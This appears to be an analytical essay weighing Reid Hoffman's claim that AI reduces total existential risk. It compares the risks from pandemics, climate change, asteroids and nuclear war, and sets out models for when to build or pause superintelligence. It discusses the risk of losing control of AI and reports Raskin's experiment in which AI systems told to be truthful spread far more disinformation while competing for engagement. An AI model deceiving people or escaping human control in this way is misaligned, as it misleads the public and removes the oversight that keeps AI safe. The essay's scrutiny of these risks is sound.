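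Hoffman overstates the case when he calls AI the only way he can think of to fight large pandemics. Masks and cleaner indoor air don't need advanced AI. Neither do laws that make DNA suppliers check their customers and orders, which were among the measures that brought the experts' forecast down to 0.4 per cent. Nobody has yet shown whether AI raises or lowers the risk of an engineered pandemic on balance.

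### Climate change

Hoffman's climate claim is mostly about inventions that don't exist yet. In a talk on *Superagency*, he argued that AI-crafted inventions could prevent climate catastrophe, according to Intelligence Squared's *LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman on what could go right*.

More ordinary uses of AI, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could also reduce emissions. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 per cent, or 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It expected the electricity used by all data centres, not only those running AI, to cause 300 to 500 million tonnes that year, up from about 180 million. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could save more, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes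 a year by 2035 across electricity, food and transport, while the power used by AI and data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

In both studies the savings are larger. They are also much less certain, because data centres will use the electricity whether or not anyone adopts the helpful applications, and the agency saw no momentum that would ensure their adoption. Making services cheaper and more efficient can also lead people to use them more. Hoffman's defence of AI's power consumption in Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) was about electricity prices, not emissions.

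Even a large cut in emissions would reduce total existential risk only slightly. Climate change can kill and displace millions of people through heat, flooding and failed harvests without threatening the survival of civilisation, and Ord puts the existential risk from it at 0.1 per cent. If that risk fell in proportion to emissions, a 5 per cent cut would remove 0.005 percentage points. The likelihood of the worst outcomes might fall more sharply, but AI could not remove more than the full 0.1 percentage points. The good reasons to use AI against climate change are mostly about preventing suffering.

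### Asteroids

Astronomers have already found more than 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. None of those found is known to be on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 that are 140 metres or larger. One of these could devastate a region but would be very unlikely to end civilisation.

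Deflection has also passed a first test. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened each orbit by 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. A kilometre-wide asteroid would be hundreds of times as massive, so deflecting one would take many years of warning or a much stronger push.

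Machine learning helps find asteroids because telescopes produce far more candidate images than people can check. Amandin Chyba Rabeendran and Larry Denneau reported in 2021 that a neural network had cut the number of candidates needing human review by 90 per cent at ATLAS, a survey for asteroids approaching the Earth. The network correctly recognised 99.6 per cent of real asteroids. But it was small and specialised, and finding the remaining undiscovered asteroids depends at least as much on new telescopes.

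However well AI does this work, Ord's estimate leaves it almost no existential risk to remove.

### Nuclear war

Hoffman includes nuclear war in his portfolio of existential risks, but in the interviews where he compares them he doesn't explain how AI would reduce it. AI might conceivably help inspectors verify arms treaties or help officers recognise a false alarm.

AI could also make war more likely. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation argued in 2018 that AI could help a country track its rival's missile launchers. A rival that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack would have a reason to fire them early.

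*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, estimates the existential risk from AI if people develop AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, by 2070. It puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe that doesn't involve losing control of AI at 6.0 per cent, slightly above the 5.7 per cent for one that does. The 6.0 per cent includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Both figures combine public forecasts with a good deal of guesswork, so they deserve little weight.

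### Would specialised AI be enough?

Much of the evidence in Hoffman's favour comes from systems built for one kind of task. One reply is that people can have most of the benefits without building superintelligence, which several researchers have argued in general terms without addressing Hoffman.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues for continuing to develop what he calls tool AI, for medicine and science among other things, while refusing to build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in *Time* in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, wrote that he might allow an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, though he would have dropped the exception if it got in the way of the halt.

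Some good evidence supports the reply. In molecular biology, smaller models are outperforming larger ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One genomics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat another with 40 billion. Kaelber also thinks the pivotal tools for designing biological drugs are not chatbots. The asteroid network is even more specialised.

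Specialised AI can still be misused. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of the same name, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards, and 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. A protein-design program is unlikely to seize power, but somebody could use it to design a weapon. Choosing specialised AI therefore reduces the risk of losing control of AI much more than the risk of engineered pandemics.

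The best answer on Hoffman's side is that specialised tools may be too slow, or may not exist when people need them. Somebody has to choose the problem, collect the data and connect one tool's results to the next. A general system could do all of this during an outbreak, and the *EpidemIQs* agents already do one small part of it. Nobody can build a specialised tool for a danger nobody has thought of, and Ord rates the risk from such dangers as highly as the risk from engineered pandemics.

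This answer is serious, but it supports general AI more than superintelligence. Today's general models can already read papers, write code and operate specialised tools, and a system between these and superintelligence might supply most of the extra speed. It is hard to say whether countering an unknown danger would take far more than human ability, because the danger is unknown.

The reply also means that Hoffman cannot credit superintelligence with vaccines and asteroid searches that people could have had without it. If specialised AI can halve the 9 per cent risk from other sources, only 4.5 per cent is left for superintelligence to reduce. By the break-even formula, if superintelligence removed all of that, it could add at most 4.5 per cent of new risk without raising the total. If it removed half, it could add about 2.3 per cent.

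## Build now or wait: the models, the critics and Hoffman's answers up to 2026

Hoffman compares a world with AI to a world without it. But many people who worry about AI want it eventually, and disagree with him about when and how to build it. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Suppose building AI now would carry a 5 per cent risk, but AI would end every other risk if it went well. Building it now would then be better than never building it, which on Ord's figures leaves a 9 per cent risk over the century. But if ten more years of safety work would cut the AI risk to 3 per cent, waiting would bring the total down to about 3.9 per cent. In this example people should wait, even though building AI now would also lower total existential risk.

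### When another year helps

If AI would end the other risks once it arrives safely, waiting another year lowers total risk when it cuts the transition risk by more than the other risks add in that year. A risk of 9 per cent a century is about 0.094 per cent a year. With a transition risk of 10 per cent, only nine-tenths of that counts, because in the remaining cases AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Waiting a year must therefore cut the transition risk by more than about 0.085 percentage points. A year of safety work that brought it from 10 per cent to 9.9 would lower total risk.

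That is a low threshold, and it would be lower still if AI removed only some of the other risks. But it assumes that the delay doesn't make AI itself more dangerous, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead, and that the other risks are no worse in the next few years than later in the century.

The rule comes from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021). If the other risks are 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, the best time to go ahead is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. A government that cares mainly about its own survival would go ahead sooner. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, it would accept an AI risk of about 9 per cent. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore raise existential risk, if it makes AI safe enough for such a government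 to gamble on but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers needed about 50 years to bring this close to zero. On those guesses, each year of work would remove about one percentage point. Based on Ord's estimates, natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 per cent a year, some 300 times less than a year of safety work would remove. If those were the only other dangers, McAleese thought humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

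The new technologies on Ord's list, including engineered pathogens, are a stronger reason not to wait. McAleese treats them as transition risks and puts them at about 8 per cent a century, close to Ord's figure for AI. On average that is still less than 0.1 percentage points a year. But if a one-year delay changes the order in which the technologies arrive, as in Bostrom's 2014 example, it can add a technology's entire risk. McAleese concludes that hurrying AI might lower total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI or becoming so. He would rather slow all risky technologies together and speed up protective ones, though he admits this takes a lot of coordination.

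He also warns of a "hardware overhang". If chips keep getting cheaper while people wait, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team.

The gain of one percentage point a year is McAleese's guess. Nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. But if the other risks are spread evenly over the century, the guess would have to be more than ten times too high before waiting stopped reducing total risk.

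### Faster growth

The best general argument on Hoffman's side is in *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), although it doesn't address him. The paper examines whether speeding up technology as a whole makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely in the long run, leaving out natural risks.

They began with state risk, which in their model depends on the technology people already have. Getting through a dangerous stage of development faster lowers the total risk, even when the next stage is more dangerous, because people would have to go through that next stage anyway. But if the world never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary speedup doesn't change the total risk.

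Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the yearly risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. In one of their examples, jumping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent.

Their result for transition risk is less favourable to speed. Here the danger comes from developing new technology, so faster development means more risk each year but fewer years. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed raised to the power *z*. The total risk of getting from one level of technology to another is then proportional to the speed raised to the power *z* − 1:

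| Value of *z* | Effect of doubling the speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Total risk falls by about 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 2 | Total risk doubles |

Nobody knows the value of *z* for AI. It could easily be above 1 if rushed developers skip tests, or if people need time to learn from one system before they build the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response widens the range of cases in which speed helps, but the overall effect is still ambiguous.

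*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite, because faster growth may lower state risk while raising transition risk.

This is a good argument against stopping technology for ever, since people would be stuck with the dangers they already have, but a much weaker one for hurrying AI. The results for state risk apply when every technology speeds up together, or when governments respond well to the new dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up the technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI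 development resembles this case if capabilities advance faster than safety research, and resembles it less if AI speeds up safety research too.

They also say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. They find that growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### What Bostrom's 97 per cent measures

Bostrom's conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sounds far more favourable to Hoffman. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette. The illness stands mostly for ordinary death. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

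If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

This does not show that AI lowers existential risk, because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. For humanity's survival, a 97 per cent chance of extinction would be far worse than Ord's 9 per cent from everything else. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom said he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but had set this aside for later work that "might never get done".

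How long people should wait also depends on whether the goal is to benefit people now alive or to give humanity the best chance of survival. Suppose the AI risk starts at 10 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's basic formula, people now alive do best if the launch happens at once, because about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. The same holds for any AI risk below about 19 per cent. But the other existential risks add up to only about 0.094 per cent a year, so humanity has the best chance of survival if people wait about 23 years, until the AI risk is down to 0.9 per cent. The total risk would then be about 3 per cent instead of 10.

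In his later models, Bostrom takes account of people who value the near future more and who don't think 1,400 years is 35 times as good as 40. These changes usually lengthen the best delay, but seldom to more than a few years. He also divides the work into two phases, before and after the real system exists. He argues that safety research goes fastest at the start of the second phase, because researchers can study the system directly and use it to help them. So in many of his scenarios the best strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before full deployment.

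In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That description fits the first half of Bostrom's advice but not the second. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to be able to stop at the last stage, when the system is ready and competitors are close behind.

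### Pauses and competition

Hoffman discussed this difficulty in late 2025 with Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, on a podcast that the center republished as *FEED DROP*. It was one of the few times a critic put the case to Hoffman in person.

Raskin said that companies were releasing a technology they could not control, faster than any before it and with the greatest possible incentive to cut corners on safety. He said that people who want to beat China imagine they are racing towards a controllable weapon, but nobody has shown that they can control it. He declined to call himself simply for or against a pause. He wanted developers to coordinate because he doubted that people would get to enjoy the benefits they want from AI if competition for dominance decided the outcome. If he is right, the race itself adds to the risk from AI, and Hoffman cannot treat that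 risk as a fixed amount that people must accept to get the benefits.

Raskin supported this with an experiment in which AI systems told to be truthful competed for likes and sales. As he remembered it, an 8 per cent gain in engagement came with 188 per cent more disinformation. This suggests that competition can lead AI systems to disobey instructions, though posting misleading content is very different from escaping human control.

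Hoffman granted that the chance of the danger Raskin described was above zero, but dismissed Geoffrey Hinton's talk of a 60 per cent risk of extinction. He called pause letters "frankly dumb" because only the careful developers would slow down, much the same reason he had given Greenberg in 2023. He did not believe that even 80 per cent of developers would slow down together. The rivals he had in mind included some people in the American technology industry as well as China. He asked critics to accept that there will be a race and suggest ways to improve the odds within it. He and Raskin did agree that companies should have to answer a set of questions about the harm their products do.

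Hoffman's objection is strong against a long pause by only some developers. If AI from careful companies would carry a 5 per cent risk and AI from careless ones a 15 per cent risk, a pause that puts the careless companies ahead could triple the risk.

A short pause by the leader is different because it can end before anyone catches up. Bostrom found such a pause relatively attractive for that reason, though he thought it was unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped.

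Gan's model gives some idea of what that year could achieve. It covers only the risk of losing control of AI, and uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months after AI has fully automated software engineering. Another month of pause lowers the overall risk if the safety knowledge gained reduces it by more than the existing models add to it during that month. In Gan's scenario, this is true for roughly the first 16 months. After that, the existing models are so dangerous that waiting longer raises the risk.

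In Gan's most cautious plan, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year before resuming development. Its computing power grows enough in that year that it can then repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The risk falls to 8 per cent, but customers get no service for 30 months. The plan keeps monthly risk below Gan's limit only if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and if the research achieves nothing, the pause only adds danger.

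These numbers are illustrative, since the starting risk is far above most estimates. Gan's basic comparison also favours pausing early, while Bostrom favours pausing late. They differ mainly over how much safety research improves once stronger systems exist, which will be hard to know in advance.

Hoffman's objection is much weaker against an agreed and verified pause, because careful developers don't fall behind if all the leading ones stop. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time if they were neck and neck, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. He also lists ways an agreement could go wrong. A country could cheat in secret, enforcement could become oppressive, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden, more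 dangerous leap when it ended. These are serious reasons to doubt that governments can make such a pause work, but they don't support Hoffman's claim that a pause stops only careful developers.

### Hoffman in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei did not want to stop altogether. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of his CBS interview, reports that he rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence because under it people would never get the medical breakthroughs. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, then shared safety standards, with governments taking part.

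The agreement between three rivals is some evidence against Hoffman's view that developers won't slow down together. But it was only a public statement, and it did not bind them or anyone in China.

Hoffman replied on 16 September in *AI for All Americans* (Hoffman, 2026), writing that there is "genuine existential risk" and that it is complicated. He called Amodei's proposal a serious attempt to combine technological leadership with safety, and applauded both it and Altman's support. But he complained that an agreement on pace would not by itself make ordinary Americans better off.

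Hoffman's support for this kind of slowdown is the main change, since he had argued for speed in 2023 and mocked pause letters in 2025. The words about existential risk are a smaller concession than they seem, because he had already accepted in April 2025 that AI was a new existential risk. He still rejected a complete moratorium because he thought that it would shift power to "less accountable hands" and that the global cooperation needed to prevent this was unrealistic.

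By December he was again arguing against slowing down. Lichtenberg (2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year*) reports that he told a *Fortune* conference on 7 December that people hope slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, and that it won't. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for Amodei, unless he meant only a general halt. It also misses the main reason for waiting, which is that safety researchers can use another year to test systems and fix the faults they find, even if they can't foresee everything. If the future is as unpredictable as Hoffman says, it is also harder to be confident that AI will lower total risk.

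At the same event he predicted a "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and wanted more computing power and effort to go into defence. He pointed to the October attacks on supermarket refrigerators in France, which he thought Iran had probably carried out using freely available AI models stripped of their safety limits. France blames a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies responsibility.

Using more AI for cyber defence makes sense whether or not Hoffman's larger argument is right, because attackers already have the models. But if AI made the attacks possible, stopping them only removes a danger that AI added.
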